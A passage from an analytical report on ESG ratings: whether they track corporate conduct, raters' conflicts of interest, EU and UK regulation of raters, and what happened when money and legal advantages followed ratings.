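Some of this gap must come from size, because campaigners and journalists pay more attention to famous companies. Among the largest quarter of companies within each group, the highest-scoring group had 138 cases and the lowest had only 11. This comparison probably doesn't fully remove the effect of size, because the researchers sorted companies by score first and by size second. The largest companies in the top group are therefore likely to be bigger than the largest in the bottom group. Companies that make no green claims are also hard to accuse of greenwashing, and they usually have low scores.

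Kathan and colleagues also measured separately how green each company appeared and how green it was. They based apparent performance on items such as emissions targets and water policies, and real performance on emissions relative to revenue and reported incidents such as damage to rivers and forests. LSEG's ESG scores had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance, while Bloomberg's had correlations of 0.38 and −0.18. The negative correlations may again partly reflect company size, since the researchers did not adjust the number of incidents for it. Over the whole period, average apparent performance rose by about 40%, while real performance hardly changed.

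Their data also cast doubt on a common way of detecting greenwashing. Many researchers subtract a company's ESG score from a score for how much it discloses, and treat a large gap as a sign that the company talks more than it acts. This method makes sense only if the ESG score measures action. The quarter of observations with the largest gaps contained 98 of 391 greenwashing cases, or 25%, as expected by chance. The quarter with the highest disclosure scores contained 54% of the cases.

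### Did the raters set out to measure conduct?

Some raters can reply that these tests judge their ratings against something the ratings were not designed to measure. In May, responding to a paper on another subject, MSCI (2026) repeated that its ratings measure only financial risk.

That answer reasonably explains why a highly rated oil company can emit a lot of carbon. It is weaker for fines and spills, which cost the company money. Tayan points out that if ratings capture this kind of risk, companies with poor ratings should later have more regulatory violations, lawsuits and bankruptcies, and researchers can check whether they do.

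The evidence he reviews on financial risk is mixed. Dunn, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski found that the shares of companies with the lowest MSCI ratings were up to 15% more volatile than those of companies with the highest. They thought the ratings might predict future risk, though only modestly. Demers and colleagues found no evidence that ESG ratings predicted which companies would cope better when Covid-19 arrived.

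A different defence applies to Refinitiv, which, according to Tayan, claims to measure transparency and commitment to ESG, among other things. A score for commitment should rise when a company sets a target. Much of the evidence on promises and company size comes from Refinitiv's scores, so some of it shows Refinitiv measuring roughly what it said it would.

Both defences are about whether the rater misled anyone. Neither makes the scores more suitable for someone who wants to reward good conduct, such as a buyer of ESG funds or a government offering a tax break, because rewarding companies for a score that measures commitment will lead them to make more commitments.

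### Which indicators tracked conduct

Records of past harm best predicted later harm. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, companies that KLD marked for hazardous waste later had higher toxic emissions and more major spills than similar companies, and those it marked for regulatory problems later paid more and larger penalties. But companies it marked for climate change concerns later had lower penalties and fewer spills, perhaps because emitting carbon dioxide is a different problem from breaking the rules on toxic waste.

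Marks in a company's favour were much less reliable. Companies with KLD's strength for "beneficial products and services" tended to have higher toxic emissions, more penalties and more spills. But companies with a strength for communications later had lower penalties, and those with a strength for well-maintained plant and equipment had fewer major spills. The second exception makes sense, because the analyst is judging the physical condition of a site rather than a document about it.

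Bams and van der Kroft compared companies' promises with their results on 14 topics and found that follow-through varied by topic. Companies did not keep their promises on eight topics, including labour practices, business ethics, water use and supply chains. On another three, including employee health and safety, promises made no meaningful difference either way. Companies seemed to follow through on wastewater and the resilience of their business.

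Greenhouse gases were the exception. Promises made eight to fifteen years earlier predicted worse results, but promises from the most recent five years predicted better ones. The improvement was small, at 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of promises, but it shows that promises can become a better sign of conduct over time.

A rater that wants to measure conduct should therefore rely mainly on measured results and official records, and give policies and targets few points until there is evidence that companies act on them. Media controversies, which make up 15% of the metrics in the OECD's study according to Mirova's summary, are less reliable evidence of conduct. Sustainable Investor's *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient* reports the OECD's warning that a company may have few controversies because it manages its risks well or because it gets little attention. Even good records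 cover only harm that has already happened, so they are less useful for rating AI developers, whose worst possible failures have not happened.

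## Who pays the ESG raters, and what rules now bind them?

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, so a rater usually has little to gain directly from flattering the companies it scores. But many raters belong to groups that sell other services to those companies, and clients of at least two of these groups have received higher ESG ratings. The European Union began to regulate such conflicts of interest in July 2026, and the United Kingdom will follow in 2028, but neither tells raters what to measure.

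### How raters earn their money

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) distinguishes the user-paid model, in which investors buy ratings, from the issuer-paid model, in which a company buys a rating of itself. An investor who subscribes to a rater's database gets thousands of ratings, so the rater earns almost nothing extra by raising one company's grade. But a rater paid by the company it grades could lose that customer by grading harshly.

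Investors don't always want strict ratings either. A fund looks greener when the companies it holds get better grades, and Tayan cites research in which highly rated funds attracted money while poorly rated ones lost it. A fund manager may therefore prefer a rater that grades those companies generously.

Other conflicts come from what else the rater or its parent company sells. ISS, for example, has rated companies and also sold them advice on improving their governance. Such a rater may hesitate to give a poor grade to a company that followed its advice, and a company may buy the advice hoping for a better grade.

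MSCI and FTSE Russell license stock-market indexes to fund managers. An ESG index is probably easier to sell if the companies in it have high ratings, which gives the rater a reason to rate them generously. *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Agrawal and colleagues that found MSCI's ratings were systematically inflated for companies in its own ESG indexes.

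Moody's and S&P sell credit ratings to the companies they rate, and both bought ESG raters in 2019. A company unhappy with its ESG grade could now take its credit-rating business to a competitor, and Moody's or S&P might lose far more revenue than the ESG rating brings in.

A rater can also have reasons to skew its grades when no company is paying it. Tayan suggests that a rater might give companies low grades to push them to disclose more, or generous grades to win recognition from them.

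### Do connected companies get better ratings?

A rater's clients could get higher ratings for honest reasons. Companies that buy more services may be better run, or the rater may know good things about them that outsiders don't. To deal with the first, researchers look for cases where a commercial tie began for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. To test the second, they look at what happened later, because a rater with better information should predict trouble better.

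*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) studies two purchases made in 2019, when Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM. The purchases made companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings into indirect clients of an ESG rater, through no action of their own.

The researchers compared the change in these clients' ESG ratings with the change for other companies. According to Mirova's summary, they measured both changes against the consensus of three other raters (Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics). For example, if Vigeo Eiris raised the ratings of its new parent's clients by 5 points relative to the other raters, and those of all other companies by 2, the estimated effect of the commercial tie would be 3 points.

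Across more than 25,000 ratings, the clients' ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th and raise the share of clients in the top quarter from 25% to about 31%.

The increase was larger for companies that did more credit-rating business with the parent. It was smaller for companies with more transparent ESG disclosures, perhaps because outsiders could more easily spot an inflated rating. But the smaller increase also fits the honest explanation, since a credit rater has less to learn privately about a company that already publishes a lot.

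The better evidence of bias is that the inflated ratings became less informative about future ESG news, when private information should have made them more informative. Li and colleagues also found that the clients issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and did so at lower cost, while Moody's and S&P kept more of their credit-rating business. The study does not establish whether analysts were lenient within the existing methods or the raters changed the methods.

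Shared owners may have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied KLD, which MSCI has owned since 2010. Because MSCI is publicly listed, they could identify its large shareholders and the other companies in which those shareholders had large stakes. They call these companies KLD's "sister firms".

KLD tended to give higher ratings to sister firms, meaning companies that shared an owner with KLD. When a change in KLD's ownership turned a company into a sister firm, KLD later upgraded it, while other raters' scores for the company stayed the same. If the company had improved, some of the other raters would probably have noticed.

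Tang and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Information.** The shared owner may pass information between the rater and the company. The researchers found modest evidence of this, mostly about minor items.
- **Influence.** The owner may lean on the rater. In support of this, the effect was stronger when the owner had a larger stake in the rater, and sister firms with high initial ratings later had worse ESG performance.
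- **Activism.** The owner may press the company to behave better. But owners who filed ESG shareholder proposals, or had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, were not linked to higher ratings.

They consider influence the best explanation but don't claim to have settled the question. Their data covers only one rater, over a fairly short period early in the market's development.

Guo and colleagues found no such bias at Deloitte China, which audits companies' accounts and has also rated every company listed on mainland China's stock exchanges since 2020. In its ratings for 2020 to 2022, Deloitte did not give its audit clients higher scores than it gave companies audited by the other three big accounting firms, or higher scores than other raters gave the same clients.

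Deloitte's ratings of its audit clients also predicted later violations, disasters and controversies better than other raters' scores did. Its ratings of companies it didn't audit had no such advantage. An auditor visits a client's sites and reads its internal files, so it may notice problems that a rater working from public documents would miss. The advantage was greatest in industries where Deloitte had more expertise and for clients that raters disagreed about a lot.

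Deloitte still won more audit clients and more work checking ESG reports after it started rating. Other raters tended to upgrade companies after Deloitte rated them highly, but they gave less weight to its high ratings of its own clients, which they seem to have distrusted.

This case shows that a rater's closeness to a company can make its ratings more accurate. A rule that keeps raters away from the companies they rate may therefore reduce bias but also deprive raters of information. The evidence covers one firm over three years, when it was still building a reputation as a rater, so it doesn't show that auditors can always be trusted to rate their clients.

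### What the EU requires

Under the EU's regulation, a rater needs authorisation from ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor. ESMA can inspect raters, fine them and withdraw their authorisation. Raters from outside the EU can qualify in other ways, such as by having an authorised company in the same group vouch for their ratings.

The regulation bans raters from consulting, issuing credit ratings and auditing. They may provide benchmarks (such as stock-market indexes), banking, insurance and investment services only if they have suitable safeguards. For benchmarks, ESMA has to approve the safeguards first. The ban on auditing was a late addition, and Guo and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the need for it.

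These bans apply only to the legal entity that issues the ratings, so another company in the same group can still sell the banned services. Li and colleagues found inflated ratings even though Moody's and S&P had acquired their ESG raters as subsidiaries, so legal separation alone would probably not have prevented the problem.

A broader rule, which may matter more, requires raters to ensure that conflicts of interest arising from their owners or the rest of their group don't affect any rating. If a rater doesn't manage such a conflict adequately, ESMA must make it resolve the conflict, and can order it to end the relationship causing the conflict or stop issuing ratings. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how strictly ESMA applies it.

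The regulation also bars a shareholder from having significant influence over more than one rater, with exceptions for small raters and raters in the same group. This rule doesn't prevent a shareholder from owning stakes in both a rater and the companies it rates, the situation Tang and colleagues studied. But raters must tell ESMA about conflicts of interest that come from their ownership.

The rules also bar analysts from negotiating fees with the companies they rate and from trading those companies' shares. After rating a company, analysts must wait nine months before taking a senior management job there.

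The rest of the regulation is largely about transparency. A rater has to publish its methods, models and main assumptions, and say whether a rating covers financial risk, impact on the world, or both. It must give separate environmental, social and governance ratings or, if it combines them, publish the weight of each. It also has to keep records detailed enough for someone to reproduce a rating, and store them for five years.

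A rater must give a company at least two working days' notice before rating it for the first time, and the company has the right to ask to see the data and point out errors. This should catch simple mistakes, such as a wrong record of who chairs the board. But a company has a reason to report only the errors that lower its score, so corrections will tend to push scores up.

Non-profits that publish ratings for free are exempt unless they charge companies to take part or users for access. A law on AI safety ratings with the same exemption would not cover the Future of Life Institute's grades.

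### The first months of the EU regime

The regulation began to apply on 2 July 2026. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, raters already in the market had until 2 August to tell ESMA they wanted to continue. Medium and large raters then had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, and those that notified ESMA can keep operating until it decides on their applications.

According to the law firm Linklaters, the European Commission published some of the detailed rules supplementing the regulation after it had started to apply, and made them retroactive to 2 July. One set appeared on 28 July, a few days before the deadline for notifications.

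Small raters can use a lighter regime for up to three years. During that time, they only have to register and are exempt from most conflict-of-interest rules, including the ban on selling other services. A rater with no more than 50 employees and €10 million in turnover would qualify, for example, provided it doesn't belong to a larger group.

ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026), dated 13 August, contains thirteen raters, all registered under this lighter regime. Five are German, four Italian, two Austrian, one French and one Slovak. None of the big international raters, such as MSCI or Sustainalytics, is among them.

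Since 2 November, ESMA has expected anyone in the EU who distributes another firm's ratings to check that the rater is on its register (*Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether any of this has changed the ratings. Researchers could test that later by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison to see whether the advantage for credit-rating clients has shrunk.

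### The UK, India and Japan

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) finalised its own rules in November 2026. Under its *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. Later that month the FCA set out the fees raters will pay, as reported in BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026).

The UK rules cover much the same ground as the EU's, including transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. Wraight (2026), in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*, reports that they apply to ratings likely to influence an investment decision and don't prescribe a method. A UK-based rater can fall within the rules even if it gives its ratings away, whereas the EU exempts non-profits that do so. The UK rules also exclude some ratings, such as those that form part of a credit rating.

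India already licenses ESG raters. Kumar and colleagues, in a critique of these regimes for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, say that strict licensing led several established global raters to leave rather than compromise the independence of their methods. They say domestic raters with shorter track records took their place. They don't name the raters that left or compare the quality of the ratings before and after, so it is hard to judge how much investors lost.

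Japan has relied on a voluntary code of conduct, which its Financial Services Agency published in 2022. Raters that sign up are expected to follow its principles or explain why they don't. The code costs little and is unlikely to drive raters away, but a rater with a serious conflict of interest can decline to sign.

### What the rules leave to the raters

According to the preamble of the EU's regulation, the law should not interfere with raters' methods or the content of their ratings, because different investors need different ratings. Its rule on methods requires only that they be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification". This fits some economists' arguments against standard methods, but it also means the law won't make raters agree.

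One rater might give a company 80 out of 100 for workplace safety because it has a good safety policy, while another gives it 30 because of its injury rate. If both publish their methods, apply them consistently and keep proper records, they meet the main transparency requirements despite the 50-point gap. An investor who reads both methods can at least see why the scores differ.

Publishing the weights of the three categories is useful, but weights cause little of the disagreement between raters. Most of it comes from scope and measurement. The duty to publish methods and assumptions should help more if raters explain how they turn evidence into a score on each topic. But the regulation lets them keep trade secrets, so some of that detail may stay hidden.

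Authorisation doesn't show that a rating is accurate either. ESMA checks how a rater is organised and whether it follows its own method. A rater that scores companies' promises can be authorised even if the companies rarely keep them, as long as it is open about what it does. So a government that wanted to reward good conduct would learn little from a rater's licence.

### Should regulators focus on company disclosure instead?

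Kumar and colleagues argue that regulators are treating ESG raters too much like credit raters. Bad credit ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, whereas a bad ESG rating leads some investors to make poor choices without threatening the financial system. Most large investors also do their own research and can stop using a rater they find unhelpful. Kumar and colleagues would rather regulators spent their time making companies publish standardised information that others can check.

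That would improve the evidence that every rater uses, while a licence changes only how one rater is run. Li and colleagues found less inflation at companies with more transparent disclosures, so better reporting may also make it harder for a rater to favour its clients.

But Christensen and colleagues found that more disclosure can increase disagreement between raters. Kumar and colleagues can fairly answer that they want comparable, audited figures, not just longer reports, and Cheng and colleagues did find that raters disagreed less about companies with more typical reports. Even with perfect data, a rater would still have to decide how many points an injury rate deserves, and a commercial tie could influence that decision.

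Kumar and colleagues agree with the EU that raters should be open about their methods and manage their conflicts of interest, which is most of what the EU's regulation requires. They object mainly to regulators deciding who may issue ratings, and would rely instead on existing securities law and voluntary codes. They also worry that investors will check less themselves if they think a regulator has done it for them.

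The FCA CBA Panel, which reviews the regulator's cost-benefit analyses, raised another doubt about the need for new rules. The FCA had estimated that more robust ratings would be worth about £80 million a year to users, and that the continuing cost would be about £6 million a year. The panel asked why users wouldn't pay raters to improve. One likely reason is that buyers can't easily tell a careful rating from a careless one, so a careful rater can't charge much more. Transparency rules help buyers tell the difference, and a voluntary code would help less because careless raters could ignore it.

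Kumar and colleagues' case also depends on how people use the ratings. They say that ESG ratings rarely trigger decisions automatically and don't determine which investments are eligible. That is less true of loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating, and it would be even less true under the European Commission's proposed "ESG Basics" label. Unlike an investor, a borrower with such a loan can't ignore a rating they distrust. The more money depends directly on a rating, the stronger the case for supervising the rater as well as the company.

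## What happened when money and legal advantages followed ratings?

Investors put billions of dollars into highly rated funds, and share prices moved when a company's rating changed, but companies' conduct changed much less. Loans and bonuses tied to ESG targets have mostly offered small rewards or set easy targets. Legal advantages tied to credit ratings were large enough to change what companies paid to borrow, but they gave raters a reason to be generous. The best evidence of improved conduct comes from Indonesia and China, where governments rated factories on their pollution.

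Economists expect ESG ratings to change companies in two ways. If enough investors prefer well-rated companies, those companies' shares rise in price, so they can raise money more cheaply and grow faster than their rivals. Badly rated companies may also improve their practices to attract the same investors. Both effects depend on investors moving enough money in response to ratings to affect share prices, and on managers caring enough about those prices to act.

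### From ratings to fund flows

In March 2016 Morningstar, a financial research firm, began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds on the sustainability of their holdings, from one globe for the worst 10% to five for the best 10%. In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) treated the launch as a natural experiment because the globes only repackaged public information, which drew investors' attention to it while the funds stayed the same.

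Over the next 11 months, investors withdrew about 6% of the money in one-globe funds and added about 4% to five-globe funds. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the globes led investors to withdraw $12–15 billion from the lowest-rated funds and add $24–32 billion to the highest-rated ones. Before the launch, the two groups had attracted money at similar rates.

Getting two, three or four globes made no significant difference. Morningstar also published each fund's exact percentile, but investors largely ignored it. A fund just below the five-globe threshold therefore missed most of the benefit that a nearly identical fund just above it received. A threshold like this gives funds near it a strong reason to cross it but leaves other funds with little reason to improve.

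Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that five-globe funds later earned higher returns. In a separate experiment, MBA students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn more and be less risky, which suggests that their good feeling about a fund influenced how they judged its finances.

Few small investors seem to look for ESG ratings on their own. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?*, surveyed 2,025 German retail investors. About two in three said they owned sustainable funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings when choosing investments. In an experiment within the survey, higher ratings led people to invest more in sustainable funds, while disagreement between raters led them to invest less.

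### From share ownership to conduct

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) studied 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. It compared each company with others whose ratings had not changed at the same time.

Two years after a downgrade, ESG funds owned 13.1% less of the company than just before it, and two years after an upgrade they owned 17.1% more. The funds adjusted slowly, which suggests that their managers were complying with mandates (such as a minimum average rating) rather than treating the new rating as urgent news about the company. The funds reacted about as strongly whether the company's management practices had changed a lot or barely at all.

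The sums were tiny. Before a downgrade, ESG funds held an average of about 0.059% of a company's shares, so a 13.1% fall took their stake to about 0.051%. In a company worth $10 billion, that means selling less than $800,000 of shares. At the end of the period, all the ESG funds in the study together owned $71 billion of a $36 trillion market.

Share prices moved much more. A year after a downgrade, shareholders had earned 2.37 percentage points less than they otherwise would have. For the same $10 billion company, that is a loss of about $237 million, which $800,000 of sales can't easily explain. Other investors may also have followed MSCI's ratings, though Berg, Heeb and Kölbel can't confirm this. They found that major media scandals did not explain the pattern in ownership. Upgrades had a weaker and slower effect on returns.

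Companies did not change how much they invested after either kind of rating change. After a downgrade, they did not improve their environmental or social practices, as measured by MSCI's own scores for management. They did improve their governance after a downgrade, but it worsened after an upgrade. The researchers suggest that governance may be the cheapest and least controversial thing to fix. When effort is hidden, companies have more reason to choose cheap improvements like this.

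The study covered five raters, but only MSCI's ratings helped explain what ESG funds owned. Disagreement between raters therefore did little to weaken the reward for a high rating, but that reward depended on one firm's judgement.

That position may affect the ratings. Investors who follow a rating prefer it to be stable, because they have to pay to trade when it changes. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a working paper in which Florian Berg and others reconstructed MSCI's scoring process. They concluded that MSCI's review committees had introduced what the researchers call a "traffic light effect", and that published ratings may be somewhat less accurate in exchange for lower trading costs.

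Lenders respond to ratings too. Steffen's *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?* describes his study with Fabisik and Schaefer of what happened when one rater changed its method and downgraded many companies at once. Among investors trading existing loans, the spread, or extra interest, demanded on loans to downgraded companies rose by about 12.5% relative to other companies. A spread of 4 percentage points, for example, would rise to 4.5. The company would pay more only when it next borrowed.

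### Evidence that investors can help companies change

Bams and van der Kroft reach a more hopeful conclusion in the February 2026 version of their paper, which covers 9,130 companies. They argue that investors may do more good by backing companies that are starting to improve than by backing those that are already clean. They use signatories of the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) as a proxy for responsible investors.

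When a company's promises rose by one standard deviation, responsible investors increased their holdings by 4.54%, but they did not respond to changes in its results. Among companies in the middle of a transition, a one-standard-deviation increase in responsible ownership was associated with a cost of equity 0.273 percentage points lower. These companies then set more ambitious goals and registered more green patents. Over the long run, their promises predicted better results.

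In the 2022 version of the same paper, companies that had promised more went on to have worse results. The new version uses more companies and two more years of data, but the reversal shows how much the answer depends on the sample and the method. Investors may also be good at spotting companies that were about to improve anyway. Using ownership from an earlier period reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel followed companies for only two years, so they could have missed slow improvements such as replacing a factory's equipment, which can take longer.

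### Funds that sold an ESG label

A fund's own claims can also attract investors' money. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same firms in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. It measured the percentage of each fund's money that was invested in companies that had broken certain laws that year.

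| Violations by companies held | Average across all funds | Difference for ESG funds |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds below | 50.5% | 2.6 points higher |
| Labour law | 36.9% | 3.8 points higher |
| Environmental law | 15.1% | no significant difference |
| Consumer protection law | 13.1% | 2.3 points lower |

The companies in ESG funds also paid larger environmental penalties. They were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions, but their direct emissions were no lower, and their indirect emissions were higher. They still had better ESG scores, because the scores tracked the amount of disclosure rather than its content. The ESG funds charged higher fees and earned lower returns than the other funds.

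The main test adjusts for the industries a fund invests in but not for the size of the companies it holds. A company with 200,000 workers is more likely to break a labour law in a given year than one with 2,000, and large companies tend to have better ESG scores. Size might therefore explain part of the labour result. That wouldn't excuse the funds, because most of them told customers they chose companies for their social or environmental conduct.

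Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, find that responsible funds choose companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees, which conflicts with Raghunandan and Rajgopal's findings. But they also find that the funds do not significantly change how those companies behave, and call this "impact washing". Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no sign of such a change either. If Heath and colleagues are right, these funds might satisfy a saver who wants to avoid owning polluters, but should not satisfy one who wants to reduce pollution.

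Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana (2024), in *Perceived Corporate Values*, found that money flowing into and out of ESG funds responds strongly when companies the funds hold get into legal trouble. Investors may therefore care about companies' conduct but notice it only when it leads to a lawsuit or a penalty.

### Signing the UN principles

The PRI asks investment firms to consider ESG issues when choosing investments. *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) studied American mutual funds after their managers signed the PRI. The funds attracted 4.9% more money per quarter over the next six quarters. At that rate, a fund would grow by about a third in eighteen months, before any investment gains.

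The funds' average ESG scores did not improve in any of the three raters' data. The funds did not buy better-rated shares or sell worse-rated ones, and the companies they held became involved in slightly more controversies. Private talks with companies could have done some good that the data doesn't capture. Kim and Yoon also accept that their estimate of the inflow is less reliable than Hartzmark and Sussman's, because firms chose when to sign.

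Signatories risked little by breaking the promise. The PRI introduced minimum requirements in 2018 with a two-year grace period, and it removed no signatories during the years Kim and Yoon studied.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) examined signatories around the world. Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios had ESG scores about 13% of a standard deviation higher than those of other investors. American signatories scored no higher than non-signatories, and those that reported no use of ESG information scored 26% of a standard deviation lower. American signatories attracted more money after signing, while signatories elsewhere saw no similar gain.

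Commercial motives seem to explain part of this difference, since American firms were more likely to sign after poor returns. Legal doubt may explain some of the rest. British signatories improved their scores relative to other British investors after the UK's Law Commission clarified in 2013 that fund managers could lawfully consider ESG factors. But the study measures portfolios by ESG scores, so even the better results outside the United States may partly reflect how well companies report.

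### Loans that reward ESG performance

A sustainability-linked loan changes the borrower's interest rate or fees according to its ESG performance. More than 200 banks made 3,400 of these loans between 2017 and 2022, according to *Financial Innovation via Sustainable Lending*. The contract may measure performance by an outside ESG rating, but it usually sets specific targets instead. Reorg (2023) found that only a small minority of the previous year's loans in the European market for heavily indebted companies used an outside rating. Borrowers mostly developed their own measures and targets.

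HASI, an American company that invests in climate-related projects, disclosed in a 2022 filing that the fee it pays its banks to keep a credit line open can rise or fall by up to 0.01%, depending on the carbon savings from its investments. The new credit line replaced one of $400 million. On an unused line of that size, HASI could save at most $40,000 a year on the fee, less than the salary of one experienced engineer.

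Other loans offer more. Reorg found that the total adjustment in the European loans was typically between 0.075% and 0.1% in either direction. Suppose a manufacturer borrows €500 million with a 0.1% adjustment. It saves €500,000 a year if it meets its targets and pays €500,000 more if it misses them, so meeting them leaves it €1 million a year better off on the loan. If that requires cutting 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at €100 a tonne, the cuts cost €2 million a year, twice what the loan terms are worth. The loan terms alone would justify the cuts only if they cost less than €50 a tonne.

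But if the company negotiates a target that it would have met anyway, it gets the €500,000 discount without doing anything extra. The bank may not object, since it can advertise the loan as sustainable. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, points out that lenders earn more interest when a borrower performs badly on sustainability, which can embarrass them.

The evidence suggests that banks make sustainability-linked loans mainly to companies that were already financially strong. *Who benefits from sustainability linked loans* (2026) finds that these borrowers default less because banks chose creditworthy companies, not because the loan terms improved them. The first banks to offer the loans attracted more deposits, but banks that started later lost deposits as concern about greenwashing grew.

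*ESG lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that the borrowers tended to have good ESG records before they took out the loans. Those that disclosed the sustainability terms of their loans in detail kept up their performance, while those that disclosed little got significantly worse. Publishing the terms may have held borrowers to their promises, or companies that intended to keep their promises may have been more willing to publish. The loans remain in use. In 2026, Xylem, a water technology company, agreed a credit line with an interest margin that adjusts for sustainability.

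### Executive bonuses

A bonus can matter more to an executive than a small loan discount matters to a company. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, found that companies around the world had rapidly added ESG measures to executives' pay. Companies that did so improved on key ESG outcomes, but their financial performance did not improve. This is some of the more encouraging evidence on private rewards, but companies choose whether to adopt such bonuses, and those already planning to cut emissions may be the most likely to pay their executives for it.

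*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined the pay disclosures of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. About half used ESG measures in setting pay. Most of these measures covered only a narrow part of what matters to workers, customers or neighbours, and outsiders could rarely tell whether the targets were demanding.

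The results at larger companies suggest that ESG targets are often easy to meet. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) found that S&P 500 executives missed all of their ESG targets in only about 2% of cases, compared with about 22% for financial targets. Some companies may have made unusually good progress on ESG, but a board that sets the target, judges the result and wants to keep its chief executive also has reasons to be lenient.

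### When the law relied on credit ratings

Governments have attached far more valuable advantages to credit ratings. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules used ratings to set how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses. Under an American rule from 2001, a bank holding $100 million of mortgage-backed securities needed $1.6 million of capital against them if they were rated AAA or AA, and $8 million if they were rated BBB. A higher rating was therefore valuable to the bank even if it contained no new information about the risk.

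*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) measured how much this kind of legal status is worth. In 2003 the American securities regulator approved a fourth agency, DBRS, which allowed investors to use its ratings to satisfy the rules. DBRS had already been publishing ratings, so the approval gave them legal force without adding information about borrowers. Afterwards, a DBRS rating one step better lowered a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, about four times the largest typical discount on the European sustainability-linked loans.

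*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) explains how such an advantage can spoil the ratings. In its model, companies pay for ratings, and the rater decides how much to spend investigating the companies.

For example, suppose 100 companies want to sell bonds. Investors would gain 10 from each of the 60 good bonds and lose 20 on each of the 40 bad ones. The rater can identify the good bonds at a cost of 100, and can charge the companies the full value of a high rating to investors. If it investigates, it earns 60 × 10 − 100 = 500. If it rates every bond highly without investigating, nobody will pay for the rating, because investors would lose an average of 2 per bond.

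Now suppose the law gives investors an advantage worth *y* for each highly rated bond they hold. The rater's profits become

careful rating: 500 + 60*y*

high ratings for all: 100*y* − 200

Once *y* is above 17.5, the rater earns more by giving everyone a high rating. Investors may know that the rating carries no information and still pay for the legal advantage. Opp and colleagues prove that, in general, a large enough advantage makes careful rating unprofitable. A smaller one can make ratings more or less informative, because the rater earns more by finding good bonds but also loses less by letting bad ones through.

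Ratings with legal force failed badly in the financial crisis. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The ratings' legal force was only one of the causes. The agencies also depended on fees from the banks that created the securities, and their models underestimated how far house prices could fall.

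In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced them partly with formulas. State insurance regulators, whom the order did not cover, had already begun to replace ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from outside firms. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that the insurance reform in effect removed the buffer against unexpected losses on these securities, and that insurers then kept more of the downgraded ones. Removing a rating from the law doesn't guarantee a better rule. Many US insurance rules, and bank rules in Europe, still use credit ratings.

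### Pollution ratings in Indonesia and China

In 1995, Indonesia's environment agency launched PROPER, a pollution rating that gave each factory one of five colours. Blue meant the factory met the legal standards, green and gold meant it did better, and red and black meant it fell short. The agency used factories' own emissions reports and checked them with inspections. According to the World Bank's *Greening Industry* (2000), about two-thirds of the first 187 factories fell short. The agency told those factories privately and gave them six months to improve before it published their names.

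*Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García, Sterner and Afsah, 2007) compared the rated factories with others outside the scheme and estimated that PROPER reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. Factories with poor records responded most, and the improvement began almost immediately. At this stage, the main reward was a better public reputation.

China began a similar colour scheme, Green Watch, in two cities in 1999. Jin, Wang and Wheeler's *Environmental Performance Rating and Disclosure* (2010) compared emissions before and after the scheme began and found that rated companies improved more than unrated ones. Companies that narrowly missed the legal standard improved more than those far below it, probably because a better colour would cost them less to reach.

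These ratings differ from most ESG ratings in ways that help explain the results. They covered a few kinds of pollution that officials could measure at a particular site, the raters could inspect the factories, and the best way to move from red to blue was to pollute less. But the owners of a red factory had reason to fear enforcement as well as embarrassment, so publicity may not have caused all of the improvement.

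China later attached financial rewards and penalties to its ratings. Under national guidelines issued in 2013, local authorities were to favour companies with the best environmental rating when awarding subsidies and recommend them for bank loans and government purchasing. They were also to suspend subsidies to the worst-rated companies and advise banks against lending them more. The study of Green Watch came before these measures, so it can't show whether they led to further improvement.

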